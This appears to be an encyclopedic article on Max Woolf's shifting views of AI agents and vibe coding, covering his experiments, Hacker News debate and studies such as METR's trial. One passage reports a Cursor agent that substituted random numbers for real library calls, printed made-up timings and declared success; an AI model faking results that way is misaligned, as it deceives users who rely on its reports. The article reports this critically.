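# Max Woolf on AI agents, coding agents and vibe coding

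## Who Max Woolf is, and the early tests of agents and generated code

Max Woolf is a data scientist and blogger in San Francisco who has worked with large language models (LLMs) since GPT-2. An LLM is trained to predict the next piece of text, and can write prose and code on request. In May 2025 Woolf published a sceptical account of AI agents and of vibe coding, the practice of building software by describing it and barely reading the resulting code. Woolf's doubts went back to a chatbot project in 2023 and some small experiments with generated code. Between November 2025 and February 2026 Woolf tested newer agents and dropped many of those doubts.

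Woolf's first job after university was testing software at Apple, which Woolf left to look for work in data analysis (Woolf 2017). Woolf had a degree from Carnegie Mellon's business school, with a computing focus, and used the blog and public code partly to make up for not having a computer science degree. One weekend project, the Big List of Naughty Strings, grew out of the testing job and had over 20,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by 2017. In *The Greatest Threat to Generative AI is Humans Being Bad at Using it*, Woolf (2023) dates the work on text generation to 2015 and lists four Python packages that came of it: textgenrnn, gpt-2-simple, aitextgen and simpleaichat. By May 2025, when Woolf published *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often*, Woolf was a Senior Data Scientist at the media company BuzzFeed.

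### How an agent works

A chat model takes in text and returns text. An agent is an LLM run in a loop that chooses tools, uses them, reads the results and continues until it judges the task done. The agents Woolf first worked with followed a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced. Woolf (2023), in *The Problem With LangChain*, prints a run of such an agent on a demonstration question: who is Olivia Wilde's boyfriend, and what is his age raised to the power 0.23? It goes like this:

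1. The model writes a "thought", that it needs a search engine and then a calculator, followed by an "action": search for "Olivia Wilde boyfriend".
2. An ordinary program outside the model runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as an "observation". The result mentions Harry Styles.
3. The model reads the longer conversation and asks for a search on Styles's age. The observation is 29.
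4. The model asks the calculator for 29^0.23 and gets about 2.169.
5. The model writes that it now knows the final answer, and the loop stops.

The model only writes text. Willison (2023), a developer who blogs about LLMs, described how an extra layer of software carries out each action and feeds the result back to the model.

Yao and colleagues define the idea formally. At step *t*, an agent has a context, which lists everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a set *A*, such as the searches it may run. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. A thought is an action from *L*. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but the agent adds it to the context, so it affects what the model does next.

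Their results were more mixed than the pattern's later popularity suggests. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM-540B model got 27.4% right with ReAct and 29.4% when it reasoned without tools. On the fact-checking set Fever, it got 60.9% right with ReAct and 56.3% without tools. When the researchers read a sample of the HotpotQA failures, they attributed 56% of the failures without tools to invented facts or reasoning, and none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning accounted for the largest share of ReAct's failures, 47%, including cases where the model repeated the same thought and action over and over. Another 23% came from searches that turned up nothing useful. On ALFWorld, a text-based game, ReAct beat methods trained for the task by 34 percentage points.

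*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for that last kind of result. Its experiments traced the success to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and found that even swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. If that is right, an agent could look capable in a demonstration and fail once someone adapted it to a slightly different task, which is roughly what happened to Woolf.

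The loop also costs money because an LLM keeps no memory between calls, so each turn reprocesses the whole conversation, as Woolf (2026) explained in a post on LLM prices. An agent whose conversation grows by 1,000 tokens (word fragments) at each step processes 55,000 input tokens over ten steps. Providers now charge less for text they have already processed.

### Chat models, coding assistants, coding agents and vibe coding

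Suppose someone wants a script that renames a folder of photos by the date each was taken. With a chat model, the person asks for the script, copies it into a file, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat. A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot in its first form, works inside the editor and suggests the rest of the script after the person types the opening line. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, gets the request and access to the folder. It writes the script and runs it. If a photo with no date causes an error, the agent reads the message, edits the script and runs it again.

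A person using tools like these is vibe coding if they describe the renaming, see that the photos look right and never read the script. Reading every line before trusting the script would not be vibe coding, even if the same agent wrote it.

If the photos are in an online album, the agent can reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect LLMs to outside tools and data. In May 2025 Woolf described both agents and MCP as a rebranding of the tools that ReAct had popularised.

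### The recipe chatbot and LangChain

In 2023 a popular way to build a ReAct agent was LangChain, a programming library by Harrison Chase. Investors had put $10 million into the company in a seed round, and then another $20 to $25 million at a valuation of $200 million, before it had any revenue. BuzzFeed had asked Woolf for a chatbot for its food brand Tasty, and later released the chatbot as Botatouille. The plan was to turn every recipe and the user's request into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. The chatbot would then find the recipes closest to the request and give them to ChatGPT along with the request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and LangChain was the favourite tool for it.

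After a week with LangChain's documentation, Woolf had made no progress. The examples ran, but they broke when Woolf adapted them for the chatbot, and once the bugs were fixed, its conversation was dull. After a month, BuzzFeed's team went back to a simpler ReAct flow without LangChain, which immediately gave better conversation and more accurate answers. Woolf's complaint in 2023 was therefore about an agent framework rather than the tool loop underneath it, which worked for the team.

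To show what had gone wrong, Woolf recreated the problem on a small scale with 1,000 recipes. The model's instructions were to talk like a whimsical television chef, open with a food pun and give the ID of every recipe it offered, which the app needed to show a photo and a link. On the first run, Woolf typed "Hi!" and got a stock greeting because LangChain had silently dropped the instructions. After Woolf found the right setting on an unrelated documentation page, the model greeted its "culinary companion" in character, but the program crashed.

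The agent crashed because of how LangChain's agents picked tools. LangChain used a prompt to get the model to write every reply as JSON, a strict data format, and then tried to parse the reply. Nothing else enforced the format, so any instruction that changed the model's manner could break the agent at random. Without the custom instructions, the agent found three suitable dinners, but it replied in a flat voice and left out the IDs. Woolf called the workflow a "very fragile house of cards" and would not release it to users.

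This was one project, using the mid-2023 version of LangChain, and many users were happy with the library. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, named Woolf among the critics but also reported that LangChain had 31,000 members on its chat server and a fan at OpenAI. Others saw similar problems. In Microsoft's *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024), engineers who build LLM systems with large customers complained of "unearned complexity", saying that customers had often settled on LangChain or on several agents at once without experimenting enough first. Woolf also expected to be told that critics of free software should help fix it, and answered that the faults were too basic to fix without breaking everyone else's code. Woolf reported losing friends and professional opportunities for criticising LangChain and similar tools.

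Woolf had already released his replacement, simpleaichat, which Willison (2023) noted in June, a month before the post. Willison highlighted how, for one of its built-in prompts, the package limits the model's reply to a single numeral, which is much harder to get wrong than a block of JSON. The README on PyPI's *simpleaichat* page says that the package supports tools in the ReAct sense but avoids the "Agent" metaphor, because a programmer can get the same behaviour from a `while` loop and debug it more easily.

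Woolf was also wary of function calling, OpenAI's own version of tools. In a December post, Woolf (2023) granted that it saved a call to the model but objected that the programmer had to trust a "black box" to choose the right tool and could not debug the choice. The same post includes a small test of generated code. Woolf asked ChatGPT for an efficient check of whether a string is a palindrome, and its answer compared the string with its reverse. When Woolf promised a $500 tip for the most efficient solution, ChatGPT gave a method that works inwards from both ends. It gave the same method without the promise of a tip when Woolf had it write an answer and then an optimised version. Woolf did not time any of the solutions.

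### "Write better code"

In January 2025, Woolf (2025) published a timed version of the test, *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them to "write better code"?* Woolf used the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set to give the least random answers. The task was to take a million random integers between 1 and 100,000 and, among those whose digits sum to 30, find the difference between the smallest and the largest. Woolf made the problem up so that the model could not have memorised a solution. Claude's first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds on Woolf's laptop.

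In one conversation, Woolf then sent only the prompt "write better code", four times. In the other, Woolf gave Claude standing instructions to fully optimise the code, defined that as using efficient algorithms and parallel processing with nothing superfluous, and threatened a $100 fine. Woolf also asked Claude to plan its optimisations before writing. In the first three follow-ups, Woolf told Claude that it had been fined and to optimise further, and in the last asked it to correct a bug. Speeds below are relative to the 657-millisecond program.

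| Answer | Vague prompt | What happened | Specific prompts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1× | Correct, simple | 59× | Correct, short |
| 2 | 2.7× | Digit sums worked out in advance | 9.1× | Wrong digit sums; heavy overhead |
| 3 | 5.1× | Crashed until Woolf fixed it | 65× | Wrong digit sums; needed a fix to run |
| 4 | 4.1× | More code, slightly slower | 100× | Wrong digit sums; needed a fix to run |
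| 5 | 100× | Ran as written, with unrequested extras | 95× | Digit sums corrected; kept Woolf's earlier fix |

Claude's last answer to the vague prompts added what it called "enterprise-level features": metrics logging, a graceful shutdown handler and a decorated table of results. Much of the speed in both conversations came from numba, a library that compiles Python into fast machine code. Woolf had never used numba, and counted discovering it as a benefit of the exercise.

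Three of the five speeds in the specific-prompt column belong to programs that solved the wrong problem. Claude had used a shortcut that adds up a number's digits in hexadecimal (base 16) instead of decimal. The decimal digits of 255 sum to 12, but in hexadecimal 255 is FF, or 15 + 15 = 30, so the program would accept it as a match. The smallest real match is 3,999. Without those three results, the specific prompts gave 59× at once and 95× at the end, while the vague one needed four requests to reach 100×.

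Woolf concluded that specific prompting improved the code faster and more consistently but was more likely to introduce subtle bugs. The results support "faster", but "more consistently" is hard to reconcile with the speedup falling from 59× to 9.1× at the first follow-up. Willison (2025) summed up the vague method as working "kind of". Claude also missed optimizations that Woolf expected it to find. For example, it never tried removing duplicates, although a million draws from 100,000 values must contain many.

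Woolf tested only one model on one puzzle, and Anthropic has since replaced that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several times, so the results are out of date as a measure of what LLMs can do. He continued to time generated code against a baseline, and later did the same with agents optimising programs in Rust, a fast compiled language.

### What Woolf said about replacing engineers

Near the end of the January 2025 post, Woolf writes that these LLMs "won't replace software engineers anytime soon", because "it requires a strong engineering ..." and because each field has its own constraints. Woolf adds that LLMs cannot distinguish average code from good, fast code without guidance.

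Woolf wrote little else on the subject before May 2025. In a post on the limits of GPT-3, Woolf (2020) remarked that the model "won't replace software engineering jobs anytime soon". He did not argue the point separately, but the rest of the post offers some support for it. He wrote that demonstrations on social media tended to be cherry-picked, and that if a usable piece of web-page code took three attempts on average, writing it by hand might be more practical.

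The experiment gives uneven support to Woolf's 2025 argument about judgement. Several of Claude's bugs stopped the program with an error message, and an agent that runs its own code would have seen those without an engineer's help. The hexadecimal mistake produced no error. Woolf noticed that the arithmetic looked odd for decimal numbers, then tested it. This mistake supports his argument better, though a routine test against the slow but correct first program would probably have caught it too. The post also doesn't consider whether companies might employ fewer engineers if each one worked faster.

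## The May 2025 case against coding agents and vibe coding

By May 2025, programmers could hand a whole task to Claude Code or to the agent in Cursor, a code editor built around LLMs. Woolf had little desire to try either, and explained why near the end of a post that month about using LLMs less often than people assume. Most of the post describes work that Woolf was glad to give to an LLM, but it also makes three arguments against agents and vibe coding and another against coding assistants.

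### What Woolf did use LLMs for

BuzzFeed's curators wanted thousands of articles sorted into a new set of categories and subcategories they had created. The usual method is to train a classifier on labelled articles, but there were none. Woolf wrote a script that gave Claude Sonnet the full set, told it to return the best-fitting category and subcategory, and sent it each article's details, with the randomness of its answers set to zero. A first working version took an hour or two, including testing, while labelling articles by hand and training a model would probably have taken days. Woolf estimated that the LLM got such projects 80% of the way, and that the remaining testing and feedback took longer than the first 80%.

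No agent was involved. Woolf's script decided what happened at every step, and Claude only picked the label.

Woolf also asked Claude for code, mostly small, easily tested pieces such as regular expressions (patterns for searching text) or a script to arrange five images in one picture. Claude was less useful for data science. Woolf handles tables with polars, a fairly new Python library, and LLMs kept producing polars functions that didn't exist but resembled those in pandas, an older, better-known library. Checking each suspicious function against the documentation became annoying.

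Though sceptical of coding agents, Woolf thought LLMs were useful, and he disagreed about this with Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry. In Woolf's summary, Zitron held that the industry was doomed because LLMs had no real use and so could never earn back their enormous costs. Woolf thought the companies might well lose their investors' money, but that if OpenAI collapsed, other firms could still run freely available models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 and charge enough per query to make a profit. He rejected hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the mental work people do, as a justification for the spending.

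### Old tools under a new name

Woolf regarded agents and MCP as a rebranding of ReAct's tools. Woolf granted that newer models follow instructions better and can take in more text, which makes the ReAct loop more reliable, and called MCP's common standard an "objective improvement". But Woolf found even simple MCP set-ups more confusing than the old ones. Woolf concluded that agents in 2025 opened no use cases that had been out of reach when LangChain first appeared, and reported never having personally found a novel one.

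In the second of those statements, Woolf describes his own experience, and there is little to dispute. The general claim is weaker, because a more reliable version of the same mechanism can make new jobs practical. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. Both models run the same loop, but nobody would build a product on the first. Real agents can also notice a bad step and go back, so their reliability depends on more than this calculation.

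Woolf wrote in the post that he was wary of LLMs' code for less popular libraries because the models had seen few examples of it. When the post was discussed on Hacker News, where Woolf posts as minimaxir, Simon Willison replied that this had changed in the past couple of months because OpenAI's newest models, o3 and o4-mini, had become surprisingly good at looking up recent documentation with their search tool. He had told one of them that some code needed Google's new recommended JavaScript library, and left it to identify the library, read enough about it and convert the code. Search was not new, as Woolf would have pointed out, but Willison could now use it for a job that had recently gone badly.

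### Experimenting or gambling

Woolf conceded that coding agents should in theory fix the complaint about unreliable code, since an agent checks its own work and can take the whole project into account. But Woolf also pointed to "horror stories" of people who had accidentally spent hundreds of dollars and still hadn't solved their coding problem. Woolf wrote that there was a fine line between experimenting with code generation and gambling with it.

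When one commenter took this to be a fear of surprise bills, Woolf corrected them: "Less surprise costs, more wasting money and not getting proportionate value out of it." So the argument is about expected value. A run is worthwhile only if its probability of success times the value of the work a success saves exceeds its cost. An agent that costs $10 a run and succeeds one time in five costs $50 per success, before counting the time spent reviewing failures. That is a good price for saving a day of work, but not for saving twenty minutes.

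Woolf relied on second-hand stories for these quantities, but some commenters had used the tools themselves. steveklabnik put the cost at about $10 an hour or a bit less, based only on short sessions. zoogeny said that an agent got stuck in a loop a couple of times a week and wasted at most five minutes each time, because the earlier code was easy to restore. If those figures were typical, a failed run wasted little time or money. But they came from people who liked the tools enough to keep using them, so they are probably more favorable than average.

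The programmer Thomas Ptacek (tptacek) answered the reliability complaint in Woolf's thread by arguing that Woolf's trouble with polars was a problem of bare LLMs, which write code from scratch and get no feedback on whether it works. When a coding agent invents a function, Ptacek wrote, "the program doesn't compile, the agent notices it", and the model tries again, usually before the user notices.

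This is right for many languages. Compiling translates a program into a form the machine can run, and in those languages this step rejects a call to a function that does not exist. Python, the language Woolf uses, does not check such calls in advance. As other commenters explained, a call to an invented polars function fails only when the program reaches that line, so the agent has to run the line, or a test that covers it, to find the error.

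The commenter usrbinbash thought Ptacek had picked the easiest case, since code with a logical error, a security hole or a missing feature still compiles. The hexadecimal digit sums in Woolf's January experiment were an error of this sort. usrbinbash also argued that having the agent write tests doesn't solve this, because if we can't trust it to write correct code, we have no reason to trust its tests. That argument goes too far, because a test can be much simpler than the code it checks, and a person can write or read the test without reading everything else.

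The discussion's most detailed account of a failure came from stefan_, who had just asked Cursor's agent, running Claude 3.7, to write a short C++ program that would time a neural network on Nvidia's TensorRT library.

1. The agent used out-of-date function calls, and the program did not compile. The agent read the errors and switched to the current calls, just as Ptacek would have predicted.
2. The next stage, linking the program to the library, failed because the agent had overwritten settings that were already correct.
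3. It wrote one new build script after another, along with test files that could not work.
4. It then replaced the TensorRT calls with random numbers, printed made-up timings, updated the project's description and declared success.

The final program compiled and ran, so the check that had worked in the first step didn't help in the last. A vibe coder who checked only that timings appeared on the screen could have believed them. Ptacek agreed that agents sometimes "spin out", and said the user should then reject the changes and rewrite the prompt, or take over part of the work. A bad run then wastes little effort, but only if the user can recognise it. A user who can't is closer to the gambler Woolf had in mind.

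### Standing behind the code

Woolf objected to vibe coding partly on grounds of professional ethics. Woolf estimated that it could get a project 80% of the way, and saw value in that for quick personal apps that are never released, or are released with a clear warning that they come as is. For serious projects, Woolf called it unprofessional to use vibe coding as an excuse to "ship knowingly substandard code", and would stand by code only when fully confident in how it worked.

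The word "knowingly" makes this claim narrow and hard to disagree with, since hardly anyone defends shipping code that they know is bad. Woolf's personal standard is stricter because it requires full confidence in the implementation. A developer who has never read a program may not know whether it is substandard, but still can't be fully confident in it. That standard rules out vibe coding for serious work but allows generated code that a person has read and tested.

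Woolf's own example shows how much reading this can take. For a project that trained models, Woolf asked Claude for code to log each training step to a small database, then twice asked it to improve the result. Woolf liked several of its ideas, including one for writing records in batches, and expected that building on this code would be faster than starting from nothing, but warned that so much code was unlikely to work without testing inside a real training run. A reader of the published chat log, Snuggly73, then asked why Claude had set the database to handle simultaneous access safely and also put a lock around every operation. A duplicate safeguard like that produces no error message, so someone has to notice it by reading the code.

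Other commenters roughly agreed with Woolf about where vibe coding is acceptable. One, andy99, who had no experience building web pages, used it to make live mock-ups to show colleagues, "obviously not to deploy". Cases between a mock-up and a serious project are harder to judge. A personal script that nobody planned to release can become something colleagues depend on, and Woolf's post gives no rule for when the standard should change.

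### Suggestions that interrupt

Woolf disliked GitHub Copilot because it was distracting. Each time a suggestion popped up, Woolf had to stop writing code, review the suggestion, and then regain focus. The effect on productivity was neutral, and since Copilot cost much more than occasionally asking an LLM a question, Woolf considered it a net loss.

This argument is about coding assistants, but Ptacek's comment wrongly said that Woolf avoided coding *agents* because they were distracting. An agent's user reviews a finished set of changes, so nothing interrupts them in the middle of a line. Agents demand attention in a different way, because the user needs something to do while the agent works and must then come back to review code they haven't been thinking about. Woolf did not make that argument in May 2025.

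### Judging tools without using them

The most damaging objection came from zoogeny, who summed up the post as an experienced LLM user admitting to no experience with the latest tools, and wrote that anyone offering an opinion based on experience should at least try the thing first.

This weakens some of Woolf's arguments more than others. The complaint about distraction is unaffected because Woolf had used Copilot. The view that people should stand behind the code they ship doesn't depend on having used any particular tool. Woolf had experience with agents in general, but most of it came from 2023. The gambling argument is weakened most because it depends on how often coding agents succeed and what they save, and Woolf had not measured either.

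Declining to try the tools has some justification. Another commenter, foobarqux, observed that with every release, enthusiasts had said that the tools *now* worked and that doubters had only seen the previous generation. Someone who tests every release on that promise will waste a lot of time, and Woolf had already lost a month to LangChain that way. This is a reason to postpone judgement, but it isn't evidence that the current tools are poor.

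Woolf told a commenter who found the post contrarian that it almost wasn't published. Woolf wrote that saying "I don't see a use for Agents/MCP/Vibe coding" could damage an engineer's career, but that there was no point in writing without being honest. In the post, Woolf also allowed that a single post on Hacker News might completely change Woolf's views on vibe coding. By February 2026, Woolf had tried the tools and written about it in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (2026).

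### Expected and measured speed: METR's trial

Two months after Woolf's post, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which reported a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial measured how far expectations of AI coding tools exceeded results. It covers the tools of February to June 2025, the period in which Woolf was writing, but newer tools have long since replaced them.

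Sixteen developers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects were large, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. For each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. The developers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, at $150 an hour, and reported their own times. When they could use AI they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use it at all. The trial's measure was

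*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, and the developers afterwards believed it had taken about 80. The raw averages show a bigger slowdown, 34%, but the jobs assigned to the AI group were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that. Its confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39%.

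Part of the explanation is that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a job right but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules, which sounds a lot like Woolf's 80%.

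For these developers, the hype was wrong even about the direction of the effect. That supports Woolf's general suspicion, but it is weaker support for the gambling argument, because many of the tasks involved code that the developers knew very well and an AI did not. The researchers warned against generalising, and said that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Woolf had conceded that vibe coding was worthwhile for small new projects.

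The trial also casts doubt on everyone's impressions of their own speed. In the Hacker News discussion, steveklabnik reported being more productive with LLMs. Woolf judged Copilot's effect neutral and was happy working quickly without agents. The developers in the trial were just as sincere and had used the tools for many hours, but they misjudged the tools' effect on their speed by about 39 percentage points.

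METR (2026) has since reported on a second experiment, which it started in August 2025 with newer tools. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

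METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI had started to drop out. Some developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so the results excluded those 90% time savings. Measuring time had also become harder, because developers worked on other things while an agent ran.

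In February 2026, METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its own data were only very weak evidence of how much.

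## The tests of coding agents from November 2025 to February 2026

Woolf reported the tests on the blog minimaxir on 27 February 2026. They ranged from small Python jobs to machine-learning programs in Rust. Most were projects Woolf wanted to do anyway, so the report is more a record of Woolf's work than an experiment.

### Small jobs in Python

In autumn 2025 Woolf's colleagues recommended GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could by then write whole files on request. Woolf tried it for data science but was unimpressed because it tended to produce overlong notebooks (documents that mix code with its results).

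It did better on gemimg, a small Python package Woolf had written to use Google's image generator. Woolf had found that the generator's newest version could draw a grid of images in one picture, and wanted gemimg to cut the grid into separate files. Woolf wrote a specification and told Copilot to implement it. The code mostly worked but had errors in areas the specification didn't cover, such as mixing up rows and columns. Woolf fixed them with more specific prompts and judged that using Copilot had still saved time.

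Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few days before Thanksgiving, and Woolf spent the holiday testing it. The first test was to write a script that collects the details of every video on a YouTube channel and stores them in a database. Woolf had written a script for the same job by hand in 2021 and chose it to be able to judge the code. The prompt included the channel, a link to YouTube's documentation and a few rules, such as not using Google's client library. The script worked the first time, collected up to 20,000 videos (the maximum) and was more robust than Woolf's old one.

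The script also leaked an API key, a password that identifies the account making a request, by showing it in the on-screen log. YouTube's interface encourages programmers to put the key in the web address, and Woolf mostly blamed YouTube for the leak. A vibe coder could easily miss this fault, because a test of whether the script collected videos would still have passed.

Opus then built a web page of each month's most popular videos, using tools Woolf chose because they were less common than those LLMs use by default. This also worked, and Woolf, who had expected much worse, moved on to harder tasks.

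### Rules, specifications and review

Before these tests, Woolf had set up an AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. Opus wrote the first draft. Drawing on earlier failures, Woolf added instructions to use polars instead of pandas, manage packages with uv, and keep passwords in one protected file. Whenever an agent did something annoying, such as putting emoji in its output, Woolf added a rule against it. After the YouTube test, Woolf added a rule about leaking keys.

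Woolf later published the files as *Agent Guidelines for Python Code Quality* (2026) and *Agent Guidelines for Rust Code Quality* (2026). Both open by requiring all code to be "fully optimized", and the Rust file still includes the threat of a $100 fine from the January 2025 experiment. The Rust file ends with a "core directive" to put clarity and maintainability ahead of cleverness. This is hard to reconcile with the opening requirement when the fastest code is difficult to read.

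Woolf wrote each large request as a specification in its own file and told the agent to implement it. According to a note in *ballin 0.1.2*, one of the resulting programs, he wanted to leave the model no room to misread his intent. After each prompt, Woolf reviewed the code, tested it against the specification and committed it to the project's history, so every change could be traced to a prompt. The published prompts omit short follow-ups, so nobody could use them to rebuild the programs exactly.

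Woolf claimed that Opus followed every rule in the rules file despite its length, and that the file might be the main difference between people who get good results from agents and people who don't. Woolf had sometimes forgotten to include the file and found the difference "very evident", but never gave an agent the same task with and without it.

### What controlled studies found

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from projects without them. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by an LLM lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. An LLM drafted Woolf's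 Python file and Woolf edited it, so it falls between the two kinds.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri read the near misses and found that the agents had failed at the programming itself, not for lack of facts that a file could have supplied. However, the study used only 17 tasks, and Khatri's simulation showed that a study of that size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

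The evidence conflicts on whether these files make agents faster and cheaper. For *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 small changes to real projects. The median time fell from 98.6 seconds without the file to 70.3 with it, and the median output from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. They did not test whether the code was correct. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished sooner. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files usually led agents to do more testing and exploring.

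If "good results" means working code, the file is probably not the main difference between users. It matters much more if good results include code written the way the user wants. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, the tool in Woolf's rules, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested agents on four open-source projects whose existing code did something differently from how the user wanted it done. With a rule in the file, 117 of 120 runs produced working code that did it the user's way, compared with none of 120 without a rule.

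The claim that Opus follows every rule looks too strong. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code one trivial rule, to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, and ran 1,650 sessions. In the standard set-up, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions, Opus 4.6 in 54.9% and Opus 4.7 in 82.0%. No model wrote the comment without the rule. The length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference, so Woolf was right not to worry about length. But the odds of compliance tended to fall during a session, by about 5.6% with each further function, and Woolf's specifications often asked for a whole program at once.

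McMillan did not test Opus 4.5, the model Woolf was describing. Some of Woolf's rules are also more likely to be followed than a bare comment. The Rust file requires the agent to run clippy, a program that flags poor Rust code, so the agent gets a reminder each time it breaks a convention that clippy checks.

Following the file can also do harm. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects in which the file contradicted the existing code, as happens when a team changes its habits without updating the file. Newer versions of Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's own tests failed. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.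 Woolf uses the same personal rules across projects, so his rule to always use polars could cause similar problems in an older project built on pandas.

### Four projects in Rust

For years Woolf had tested new LLMs by asking for a Rust program that draws word clouds. Woolf knew only basic Rust, but could tell that the programs were too incomplete to work. Rust was attractive because a library called PyO3 lets Python programs call Rust code, so Python users get Rust's speed without learning the language.

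**icon-to-image** turns icons from a font file into pictures of any size. Woolf's specification had 11 requirements, including one to draw the shapes with fontdue, a library Woolf remembered as the fastest. Opus met all of them on the first attempt, but large icons had straight edges where there should have been curves. After Woolf sent a picture of the problem, Opus searched the web, confirmed that fontdue gets its speed by only partly drawing curves, and switched to another library that Woolf had suggested. Woolf took responsibility for the mistake of specifying fontdue. An agent has little room to correct a bad choice in a specification that leaves nothing open to interpretation. The whole project took about 10 prompts, and the result runs roughly ten times as fast as Woolf's Python version from 2021.

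The word cloud program finally worked too, and Opus built a version that runs in a web browser. Woolf held back its release to polish the design.

**miditui** is a program for composing and playing music in a text terminal. Opus could not see the terminal's screen, and the program had many interface bugs. For example, clicks landed in the wrong place because the code ignored scrolling. If a list has scrolled down by 20 rows, a click on the third visible row should select item 23, not item 3. Woolf, who had spent five years testing software without access to its code, found these bugs by hand. Opus fixed them easily once he described them.

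**ballin** simulates bouncing balls in a terminal, using Braille characters as tiny dots. Woolf expected it to manage a few hundred balls, but it handles over 10,000 at an "effective 120+ FPS" (frames per second), according to minimaxir's page for *ballin*. Woolf later asked Opus to upgrade the program's physics library, and the program crashed. The errors seemed to come from the library, but Woolf couldn't rule out that Opus had misused the new version, or reduce the crash to the small test case that the library's developers would need to investigate it. Woolf blamed this on having built the program entirely with agents. Woolf doesn't mention asking an agent to write the test case, which might have worked. Still, Woolf's standard for serious software in May 2025 was full confidence in how the code works, and ballin would not have met it.

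### Optimising in passes

In February 2026 Woolf turned to data science. The fastest versions of some algorithms need Nvidia graphics chips, which Woolf's MacBook doesn't have, so Woolf asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex and then the better GPT-5.3-Codex, to write new ones in Rust. Each algorithm got its own project and the same eight prompts:

1. Write the package, then benchmarks on typical sizes of data.
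2. Clean up the code and optimise it further.
3. Look for weaknesses in extreme cases, and estimate what fixing each would gain.
4. Use those findings to bring every benchmark down to 60% of its running time or less. Repeat until it stops improving, and don't tailor the code to the benchmark's inputs.
5. Do this again with settings tuned to the data and to the processor's threads.
6. Make the package usable from Python.
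7. Write benchmarks that compare it with an existing Python package.
8. Accuse the agent of possibly having cheated, and tell it to bring its outputs close to those of a trusted implementation.

This gave speedups of at least two to three times. Woolf then tried chaining two agents. Codex had to cut the benchmark run times to 60%, and Opus had to cut them to 60% again. Opus then had to reduce any differences from a trusted implementation without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%.

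In the prompts, Woolf describes the 60% target as "1.4x faster", but a program that runs in 60% of the time is 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. Two such passes leave 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the original time, a speedup of 2.8 times, or about 2.6 if the accuracy step slows the program by the full 5% allowed. Woolf reported a sixfold total speedup for icon-to-image and the word cloud program, which is possible because the target was a minimum. Woolf said that Codex often achieved a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times and Opus then achieved more. To reach six, Opus would have had to make the programs another three to four times as fast.

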